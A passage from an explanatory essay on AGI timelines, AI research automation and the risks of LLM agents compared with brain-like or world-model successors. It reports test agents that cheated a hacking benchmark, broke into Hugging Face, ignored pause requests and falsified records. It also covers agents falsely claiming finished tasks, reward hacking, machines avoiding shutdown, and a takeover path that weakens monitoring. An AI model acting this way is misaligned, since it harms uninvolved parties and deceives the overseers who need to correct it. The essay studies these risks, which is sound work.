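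But calendar years are a poor measure of a search that has sped up. Suppose half of all the work on the problem was done in the past twelve years. If we apply the same rule to work instead of years, the chance reaches 25% once the total amount of work has grown by a third, which would take eight years at the recent pace. The rule can therefore support either side, depending on whether we count years or work.

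### From first results to superintelligence

Byrnes also thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, reaching superintelligence will take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research (a person-year is one person working for a year). In AI 2027, a well-known scenario that several forecasters published in 2025, the same progress takes millions of person-years. In calendar time, Byrnes expects it to take between zero and two years, and he doesn't rule out a single training run passing both points in the same week.

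Byrnes's main reason is that he believes intelligence has a fairly simple core, so there would be little to add once researchers had found it. He also argues that a brain-like system would lack the head start an LLM gets from imitating human text, so it would have to solve the hard problems of learning before it could do anything impressive. Little would then stand between it and superintelligence. He compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to go far beyond it. Developers could then add more artificial neurons, run the system faster and make copies that share what they learn. If the developers got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on details of the brain that would suddenly make sense.

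Greenblatt replies that a weak version of the new paradigm will come first. Developers would run it on an enormous cluster to make up for its inefficiency and probably combine it with LLMs. He expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

He also interprets the history of game-playing programs differently. Chess and Go programs took many years to improve from ordinary to champion level. Even for AlphaZero, he estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times as much computation. In general, he expects a tenfold increase in computation to produce much less improvement than it did in Go.

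Greenblatt has the better evidence, because every AI system that has reached a human level at a broad range of tasks was useful but flawed for a long time first. Byrnes can answer that those systems were all LLMs, which learn by imitation, so their history isn't a guide to something that learns another way. But his range has no comparable evidence behind it. It depends on his belief in a simple core, and someone who thinks the brain combines twenty separate tricks should expect the last ten to take more than 30 person-years.

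### How much AI research does AI already do?

The new paradigm could also arrive sooner if LLMs helped to find it. Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research they have handed over to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from 0 to 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At level 4, called "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, solve it and apply the solution without human involvement.

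Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February and 26% in August. None of the work had reached level 5. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the industry has no standard method for such ratings. The share of work an AI leads is also an imperfect guide to progress, because people tend to create more work for cheap labour.

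OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

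The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR also guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

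Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up. But self-reports don't always exaggerate the acceleration. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated it, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Why twelve times the productivity is not twelve times the progress

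Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model told METR that it made them about twelve times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it reflects impressions. Even if it were exact, the pace of research might only roughly double. If researchers spend half of a project thinking and coding and the other half waiting for experiments to run, making the first half twelve times as fast cuts the project to 0.5 / 12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of its former time. They would then finish 1.8 times as many projects.

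Nobody knows how much a given gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress. In April 2026, when Anthropic's staff estimated their gain at about four times, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it was seeing. Redwood Research disagreed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that a fivefold speed-up of human labour would be enough. The later figures look closer to Redwood's guess than to Anthropic's estimate. If Redwood's guess is right, a real twelvefold gain should have more than doubled progress, so the staff may well be overestimating how much the model helps them.

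The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without people, less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete in practice with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the popular forecasts implied. METR and Naam may both be right, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, mostly at one company, while Naam looked at messier work at two others.

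### Engineering and new ideas

Much AI research is engineering, such as writing code, running experiments and finding out why a training run failed, and LLMs have become very good at parts of it. In one benchmark, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. None of these figures measures whether an AI can think of a new paradigm, and inventing the transformer is much harder than reproducing a paper on transformers.

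Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement, by comparing the next step a person chose in research sessions with one a model proposed. According to gentic.news, the model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. This is real progress in a skill that the research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study badly lacked. But a person had already chosen the problem in these sessions, and Anthropic thinks people are still better at deciding which problems matter and when an approach has hit a dead end. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

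Byrnes expects this to remain true. He grants that LLMs will probably help researchers find the next paradigm, but only as Google or PyTorch (a standard software library for building neural networks) already does. Even if LLMs discovered it almost by themselves, he says he isn't sure he would care, because the period he worries about begins after the discovery.

How much LLMs could speed up the search depends on what is slowing it down. If researchers spend 80% of their time waiting for an insight that LLMs can't supply, then even instant engineering would only shorten a 20-year search to 16 years. But several proposed successors already have their central idea and need people to make it work. The H-JEPA team, for example, had to find out why its model ignored the robot and then test a fix. LLM agents could run hundreds of such small experiments overnight. They could therefore help a different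 lineage arrive sooner without having an original idea, so Byrnes's comparison with a search engine seems to understate how much they could help.

LLMs could also delay a different lineage. Byrnes points out that a new paradigm will struggle to attract attention or money until it can do something that LLMs can't, and LLMs keep getting better. Most of the AI labour in these reports also goes into improving the next LLM, so a doubling of Anthropic's pace doesn't mean that research on the cortex is moving twice as fast.

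### What experts expect

Sceptics often cite a survey of 475 AI researchers, published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of them thought scaling current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The question was about making current approaches bigger, not about whether LLMs with new training methods, tools and memory could achieve AGI, or how long a new approach would take. The researchers also answered before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026.

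Forecasts in surveys that ask for dates vary widely, partly because the surveys define the target differently. In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, according to ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* They gave an even chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116, although the two targets sound nearly the same.

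A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 gave 2050 as its median date for AGI, assuming AGI arrives this century. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, explains that the panel's definition requires AI to beat the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts AGI in 2027 but doesn't define it.

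Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. These results are a good reason to move forecast dates earlier if they assume steady progress with LLMs, but they are little help in predicting when someone will make a new discovery.

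Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In April he had listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems, so he evidently thinks researchers can solve them quickly. He has an obvious commercial interest, and he admits that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments take AI more seriously. He has also set a demanding test, much like the one Zahavy imagines. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity.

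In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and how soon they expect it. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Of the respondents, 52.4% (54 people) thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Another question found that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, a total of 68 people. With only 103 respondents, at least 19 must be in both groups. The sample is small, and a few people may have answered carelessly, but a sizeable minority evidently think that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it isn't far off.

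## Are language models harmless if they are not the route to superintelligence?

People who think LLMs will never reach AGI often conclude that they can't be very dangerous. The best argument for this is that a text predictor has no goals of its own. It does nothing until someone prompts it, and its output stays text until someone connects it to other software. Any harm it does is therefore harm that a user wanted or carelessly allowed, and could have done anyway with a search engine and enough time.

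Two parts of this argument are testable: that LLMs do no harm unless someone tells them to, and that they add little to what people can already do.

### Screwdrivers and jets

The blogger Curtis Yarvin argued in a 2023 Gray Mirror post, *GPT-4 invalidates the Turing test*, that LLMs can associate ideas but not reason, and that nobody can take over the world without thinking. He compared asking whether an LLM is aligned to asking whether a screwdriver is. He predicted that no one would let LLMs act as agents, and said that doing so was "not even dangerous", except in the way that letting a train run away is dangerous. He also argued that an agent's impact depends on how much people trust it, and that people wouldn't trust a machine they couldn't understand. He did expect LLMs to do some harm, by making most office workers useless.

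LeCun now takes a similar view of takeover but relies more on engineering. 박 reports that in Seoul in October 2026 he said today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. He added that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. With that comparison he concedes that safety depends on the standards, because a jet is very dangerous if its makers ignore them. He told Forlini that the year's incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them.

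### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they instead coordinated on an improvised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

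Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, Byrnes's critic, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators had too many records to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, so some of the more detailed figures are approximate.

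The attack grew out of attempts to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out the codes without doing the tasks. But they wrote that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

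According to OpenAI, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face had gone to the police and made the intrusion public on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI confirmed five days later that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords. The intrusion harmed a company that had no part in the test, though the harm was modest compared with that of large cyberattacks.

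### Had anyone told them to?

Nobody had asked these agents to hack Hugging Face, though LeCun is right that people had asked them to hack something. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task before joining it. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly took part. A few declined, including one quoted by OpenAI that called the attack "clearly unethical".

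Marcus wrote *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* before most of these details came out. He took some comfort from the fact that the system hadn't set itself a high-level goal and was only trying to cheat on a test. That is a fair description of how the attack began. But METR later found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and one wrote that it had "diverged" from its original task. People had supplied the first goal, and the agents then pursued others that no person had chosen. The harm to Hugging Face was the same whether the agents had goals or only mimicked having them.

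In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport warns against reading too much into what the agents wrote. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at an action, and a model that is told it is an AI is more likely to write like a character in science fiction. This is a good reason to doubt detailed accounts of the agents' motives, but not what they did, because Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions in its own logs.

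Several people who studied the incident object to the idea of malicious machines. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. They may well be right, but an agent can break into a company without malice.

There is good evidence for LeCun's claim that OpenAI could have prevented the incident, but it didn't, despite being one of the richest AI companies in the world. OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. When it later gave the models ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Monitoring that OpenAI already used elsewhere would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in. But nobody had switched it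 on for these tests, and the company had failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet.

### It was not only OpenAI

Furze's *Rogue AI* (2026) reports that three of the world's largest AI laboratories admitted within a fortnight that their models had broken into other people's computer systems. It also reports that a government in the Asia-Pacific region lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. Furze argues that people should worry because none of this amounts to a rogue AI. Brangham and Norris's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, from PBS, reports that Anthropic and Meta both had incidents similar to OpenAI's. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI disclosed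 in September that its agents had also probed US government websites during the summer.

AI companies mostly report on themselves, which makes METR's outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack more valuable. METR took no payment for it beyond free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

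LLM agents can therefore do harm without being told to. But the best-documented attack happened during security tests, where OpenAI had asked for hacking and relaxed the safeguards, so it is a poor guide to how often agents would launch such attacks in ordinary use.

### Four kinds of harm

Acting outside its instructions as an agent is only one way an LLM can do harm, and most of the others don't require anything close to AGI.

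| Kind of harm | What happens | Does it require general intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone uses a model to harm others | No, one dangerous skill is enough |
| Accident | A model gets a task wrong and the mistake does damage | No, poor understanding makes it more likely |
| Over-reliance | People stop checking work that still contains errors | No, the model only has to seem reliable |
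| Loss of control | A model acts against its operators' wishes and they fail to stop it | Not for a break-in, but probably for a takeover |

### What a model adds to a criminal's abilities

The second part of the harmlessness argument is that users could have done the same things without an LLM. This is true of some users, such as expert hackers who could break into a company on their own, but most people couldn't. Even an expert would find it much harder to work in 700 places at once without an LLM.

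Before he left Meta, LeCun dismissed some of the evidence of misuse. After Anthropic reported a large cyberattack that AI carried out with almost no human oversight, he accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would hurt open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such rules, but his suspicion is harder to apply to the July break-in, which the victim detected and announced before it knew whose models were involved.

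LLMs help defenders too. Hugging Face's detection system uses them to pick out suspicious activity, and its staff used LLM agents to reconstruct the attack. Whether attackers or defenders gain more overall is still unclear.

LLMs may also make it easier to deceive people. The European police agency Europol warned in 2023 that criminals could use them to write more convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, and to produce them faster and on a much larger scale. It added that LLMs could imitate how a particular person speaks, according to Marcus's *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023). This was a forecast, but a swindler can talk to only a few victims at a time, while software can hold many conversations at once. Even a system no better at deception than a human swindler would therefore let criminals target more people at once.

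The evidence on biology is more reassuring, at least for novices. A randomised trial found that LLMs from mid-2025 gave novices no significant help with laboratory work, perhaps because explaining a procedure isn't enough for someone who has never worked in a laboratory. The trial can't rule out a small effect, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial of 2026 models. Experts may benefit more than novices. The argument that users could have done the same thing without an LLM may therefore still be roughly true of amateurs in a laboratory, but it is much less convincing for hacking or large-scale fraud.

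### Dangerous because unreliable

Marcus thinks an LLM's stupidity is a large part of the danger, whereas the popular view is that it makes the LLM safer. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he coined the term "MAI risk" for the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used and connected to other systems. He argues that power matters most, and that power usually means access, so even an idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

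Yarvin and Marcus agree that an agent's impact depends on what people let it do. Yarvin expected people to withhold access from machines they didn't understand, while Marcus expected them to grant it. Marcus was right about this, since companies were running tens of thousands of agents by 2026.

Simple misunderstandings matter more once a system can act. When a voice assistant of the last decade misheard a request, the result was only annoying. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked for coffee and buys a coffee plantation. Marcus, in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, argues that LLMs have no concept of what it means to delete a database, so whether they delete one depends on what they happen to mimic. The studies of what happens inside LLMs suggest that they represent more than he claims, but an agent that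 only partly understands databases can still delete one.

People may not notice such mistakes quickly. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers tested LLM agents in realistic conditions for three weeks in February 2026. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not.

Over-reliance can cause more tasks to end badly even as models improve. As a made-up example, suppose a model gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and its users check everything and catch 95% of the mistakes. Then 0.5% of tasks end badly. If a better model gets just 2% wrong but its users stop checking, 2% of tasks end badly, four times as many. A contributor to wonro's *Feeding on Garbage* compares this gradual loss of caution to what happened before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, when people got used to warning signs because nothing had yet gone wrong.

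Unreliability doesn't protect the target of an attack much either. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of finding a way into a system, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or 99.9%, and it could then show the others how. But Marcus's account doesn't fully explain the July break-in, because the agents found security flaws that nobody had known about. He told PBS in August that such agents are "not actually that smart", but the break-in resulted from both their skill and their poor judgement about what they were allowed to do.

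### How close was this to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, thinks the incident was much more serious than a break-in. In a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is struck by the number of agents, their willingness to make sacrifices for the group and their attempts to falsify records of their own actions. METR found such falsification in about 7% of the records it examined, though all the cases were small.

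Cotra expects that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the monitoring meant to catch them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, they could gain control of the development of later systems, and governments and armies might eventually depend on those systems.

The July evidence covers only the beginning of this path. The agents weren't trying to hide from people, and their falsified records were meant to fool an automatic scorer. They got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. A large batch of runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish. After that, all the coordinators METR had identified were gone and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. Other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July,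 but a security alert the same day led OpenAI to start shutting the tests down. The investigators didn't assess whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

A group of agents is far from being able to take over the world if it loses its organisers when their runs end and works for days to fool a check that doesn't exist. Cotra's "more than 50%" is also a personal impression, and there is no agreed scale for measuring it. But her forecast requires agents somewhat better than July's, and companies and governments that keep giving them more work and checking less of it, not a single system that outwits everyone.

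## Would a successor of a different lineage be more dangerous or safer?

LLM agents did harm in 2026, but we can't tell from that whether a different kind of AI would do more harm or less. LeCun told Forlini that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction, and he expects the systems he is building to be safer than LLMs. Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 1* that even if AGI is 25 years away, he is much more likely to die in a catastrophe caused by superintelligence than from all other causes combined.

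Yet LeCun and Byrnes both imagine an AI that learns a model of the world, uses it to plan, and chooses between plans by a standard that its programmers built in. LeCun calls that standard a cost, which the machine tries to minimize, and Byrnes calls it a reward, which the machine tries to maximize. They disagree mostly about whether anyone knows how to write that standard.

### LeCun's guardrails

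In *World Models* (2026), his slides for the April lecture at Brown, LeCun contrasts two ways to build an agent. An LLM agent, he says, goes straight from a situation to an action without imagining what the action will do. His own agents would search for actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails". A world model such as a JEPA would predict the state of the world *ŝ*(*t*) after each step *t* of a plan. With *T* steps in the plan, the search would be to

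minimise Task(*ŝ*(*T*))

subject to Guardrail(*ŝ*(*t*)) ≤ limit, for every guardrail and every step *t*

For a robot that fetches coffee, the task cost might be the distance between the cup and the person who asked for it. A guardrail might limit how fast the arm moves near people. The planner would then reject any plan that swings the arm quickly past someone's head, even if it delivered the coffee sooner. In a layered planner, each level would have its own guardrails.

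LeCun calls this being safe by design. He contrasted it with fine-tuning in slides for a Harvard lecture (LeCun, 2024), and made the same point about LLMs in a Paris talk that the blog Language Log transcribed in *AMI not AGI?* Fine-tuning makes a dangerous answer less likely, but the right prompt may still produce it. A planner with guardrails would check every plan just before acting on it. This is an advantage when engineers can state a rule exactly and the machine can measure whether it is obeying, as with a speed limit.

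LeCun's description of LLM agents is out of date, since they can now write out and compare plans before they act. Developers can also put hard checks around an LLM, such as one that blocks any command that deletes a database. But these checks usually test the action itself, whereas his guardrails would test its predicted consequences.

It is also unclear how hard his constraints are. In slides for a 2023 lecture at MIT, LeCun (2023) described guardrails as "immutable objective terms" and said that the system minimises its objectives. That suggests adding the costs together:

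total cost = task cost + λ × guardrail cost

where λ is a fixed weight. Suppose a slow, safe plan has a task cost of 10 and a guardrail cost of 0, while a fast, risky plan has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 3. A hard limit of 1 on the guardrail cost rules out the risky plan. If the planner adds the costs and λ is 1, the totals are 10 and 5, so it takes the risk. Raising λ to 5 makes the totals 10 and 17, which restores the safe plan, but a big enough gain on the task could still outweigh the guardrail. Hard limits avoid this trade-off, though sometimes no plan will satisfy them all. A coffee robot can then stop where it is. An aircraft can't.

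### Who writes them?

Byrnes raised this problem in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun's 2022 paper describes a machine with an "intrinsic cost", a fixed module that training can't alter and that serves as its basic drives. LeCun suggests it might include hunger, pain, curiosity, and pleasure in human company and praise. Byrnes complains that LeCun offers only brief ideas about what to put in the module, and no detailed argument that the resulting machine would be controllable or kind.

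He thinks some of the suggested drives would make the machine harder to control. A robot that dislikes having a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals give a machine the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Leaving out hunger and pain wouldn't remove the problem, because a machine that badly wants to design a better solar cell has those reasons too. Curiosity may be impossible to leave out, since the machine might not learn without it.

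Byrnes also tries to work out how LeCun might build in kindness. People could watch video from a robot's cameras and rate, from 1 to 10, how much joy or pain nearby humans seem to feel. A network would learn to predict their ratings, and developers would freeze it and make it part of the robot's cost function. The robot could then get a nearly perfect score by strapping people into beds and keeping them on heroin, because they would be close by, happy, grateful and free of pain. Byrnes uses this example to show that the score fails to capture what its designers meant, though he doesn't insist that a robot would do exactly this.

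He admits that he is filling in the details of a vague proposal, so LeCun may have something better in mind. But the 2026 slides still show guardrails only as labelled boxes in a diagram and give no example of one. A rule like "keep the arm below this speed" is easy to write as a cost function, but nobody knows how to do the same for "don't manipulate anyone".

### A planner that finds the loopholes

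Even a perfect rule would fail if the world model made mistakes, because the planner checks only the model's predictions. The model's summary of the world may also leave out what the rule is about, such as the colour of a traffic light.

Searching through many plans makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose the world model wrongly classifies one dangerous shortcut in 1,000 as safe, and its errors are independent. If the planner evaluates 1,000 dangerous shortcuts, the chance that at least one passes the guardrails is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If it evaluates 10,000, the chance is over 99.99%. Shortcuts score well on the task, so the planner will tend to choose one that passed. Better search can therefore make the machine less safe unless the world model and the guardrails improve with it.

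The same thing can happen to a learned score for kindness. Byrnes imagines a robot that enjoys films of happy people, starts editing its own films, and finds that certain odd textures raise the score far more than real happiness does. He expects the worst errors in machines that can invent new technology, because their plans would be unlike anything in the data used to learn the score.

A system that takes a new picture after every action, as V-JEPA 2 does, would catch many mistakes before they did much damage. A cautious planner could also avoid plans whose results its world model can't predict confidently. Neither precaution helps if the world model is confidently wrong about something irreversible. LeCun's design may well be safer than an LLM agent for a warehouse robot whose engineers can list the hazards, but he hasn't shown that an AI as intelligent as a person would be safe if it were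 built this way.

### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes asks why an AI takes a particular clever step. For an LLM, he says, 99% of the answer is that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances. For brain-like AGI, 99% of the answer would be that the step is part of a plan the AI wants to carry out because of rewards it has received.

He illustrates the LLM figure with made-up probabilities of writing a correct proof of a hard theorem:

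| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pretraining | 0.1% |
| After training on preferences | 1% |
| After RL with verifiable rewards | 30% |

Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and everything afterwards multiplies it by 300. Measured in powers of ten, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the increase, a little less than his 99%. The numbers are guesses, but they explain why he thinks LLMs get most of their behaviour from people. People who are kind in the training text usually aren't hiding a plan to betray someone, so an LLM that copies them usually isn't either.

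A brain-like AGI would learn about people without copying them. Byrnes imagines watching a man queue for ice cream. Most people pick up a little of his mood, or feel some urge to fit in with the others in the queue. Someone with no social instincts learns only that queueing is a way to get ice cream. Understanding the man's feelings wouldn't make such a person care about them, just as a hunter can predict what a deer will do and still shoot it. Byrnes expects an AI without built-in social instincts to treat people as complicated parts of its surroundings that it can use.

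The successor's rewards would come from code, and machines often satisfy reward code in ways its programmers never intended. One program learned to pause Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Developers could instead reward whatever human judges approve of, but Byrnes thinks the AI would learn not to get caught doing bad things, which looks the same from the outside as not doing them.

Byrnes's argument also applies to LLMs as developers give them more RL. He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into kind behaviour that would stay kind, kind behaviour that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and everything else. Training on human preferences mostly removes the third group and leaves the ratio of the first two unchanged. RL with verifiable rewards selects for success by any means, which he thinks favours betrayal. The agents that broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test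 are consistent with this, though the incident doesn't prove that RL was the cause. If developers did turn LLMs into AGI, he expects they would use much more RL and have the models keep learning after deployment, which would remove the reasons today's LLMs are fairly safe. A close relative of Claude could then be more dangerous than a JEPA planner with modest goals.

This argument is mostly theoretical. Programs such as AlphaZero learned entirely from reward and never schemed against anyone, but they knew only a board game, so they are little help in predicting how a reward-driven system that understood people would behave.

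### Could the successor be kind?

If developers can train a brain-like system partly by imitation, as Greenblatt expects, it could start with some of the human decency that LLMs get from text. But Byrnes's account of LLMs suggests that enough RL would remove that decency. Nobody has built such a system, so there is no way to measure how much would remain.

Developers might also copy the source of human kindness. Most people find cruelty unpleasant even when it would benefit them, so some mechanism in the brain must make them feel that way. An AI modelled on the brain could have the same mechanism. Byrnes agrees that this is possible and is working on it. He guesses that the human genome builds in compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of readable code. He thinks the reward would have to depend on more than outward behaviour, so that the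 AI couldn't earn it just by acting kind.

This possibility makes him more hopeful than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks human extinction is almost certain on the present course. Evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly, by selecting genes that built drives, whereas programmers can write an AI's drives directly. But nobody knows what that code should be, and an AI might become highly intelligent without it. Human psychopaths show that a person can be intelligent without being kind. Developers in a hurry could therefore copy the parts of the brain that make it capable and leave kindness for later. Even a faithful copy of human motives would include selfish ones.

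### Little warning and many builders

Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years or less, on cheap hardware. He expects that its developers wouldn't release it before then, because they would need little money from customers and their engineers would be more useful improving the system than selling it. Training one from scratch to adult level might take a couple of weeks. People have been able to learn from years of minor accidents with LLMs, but they wouldn't have that chance with the new kind of AI.

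He estimates that tens of thousands of groups and individuals around the world could use the method once it was known. He thinks the only realistic way to slow down would be for one group to get far ahead, keep the method secret and use its lead for testing, which would gain months at best. He also expects the first superintelligence to be able to crush any rival if it chose to, so everyone's safety could depend on whoever built it first. One reader replied that this also means only one group would have to succeed.

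If Greenblatt is right that weaker versions will come first, developers would have more than a year of experience with them before anyone could train a superintelligence cheaply. Another reader hopes that brain-like systems will learn poorly at first, and that watching them improve will frighten people into taking precautions.

### Which safety methods would carry over?

People have developed most current safety methods for LLMs, and each relies on some property that a successor might lack.

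| Method | Property of LLMs it relies on | JEPA planner | Brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's reasoning | It reasons in human language | No text, but people could inspect its plans | Only what it chose to tell people |
| Studying the network's internals | Its weights stay fixed, and many of its concepts match words | Largely | Partly, since the network would keep changing |
| Training on human preferences | It has already learned decent behaviour from text | Perhaps as a guardrail, with the flaws above | Byrnes thinks not, Greenblatt thinks so |
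| Rules triggered by computation or large data centres | Its training takes enormous computing power | Today's are far too small to trigger them | Not if Byrnes is right about hardware |

**Readable reasoning.** People can check an LLM's written reasoning for signs that it intends to cheat. That reasoning doesn't always match what the model did. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, did a sum one way but explained it using the method taught in school. A JEPA planner would instead leave a list of predicted states with a score for each. Engineers could check which guardrails it had applied, and might turn the states into rough pictures, as Maes and colleagues did. A brain-like AGI would do most of its thinking silently, as people do.

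Researchers can use probes and interventions to study the internals of any network whose activity they can record, including Othello-GPT, which was trained on no English text. The J-lens works only on models that write, because it names concepts using the model's own vocabulary. If a system kept learning after its release, any map of its network would go out of date, as would tests done before release.

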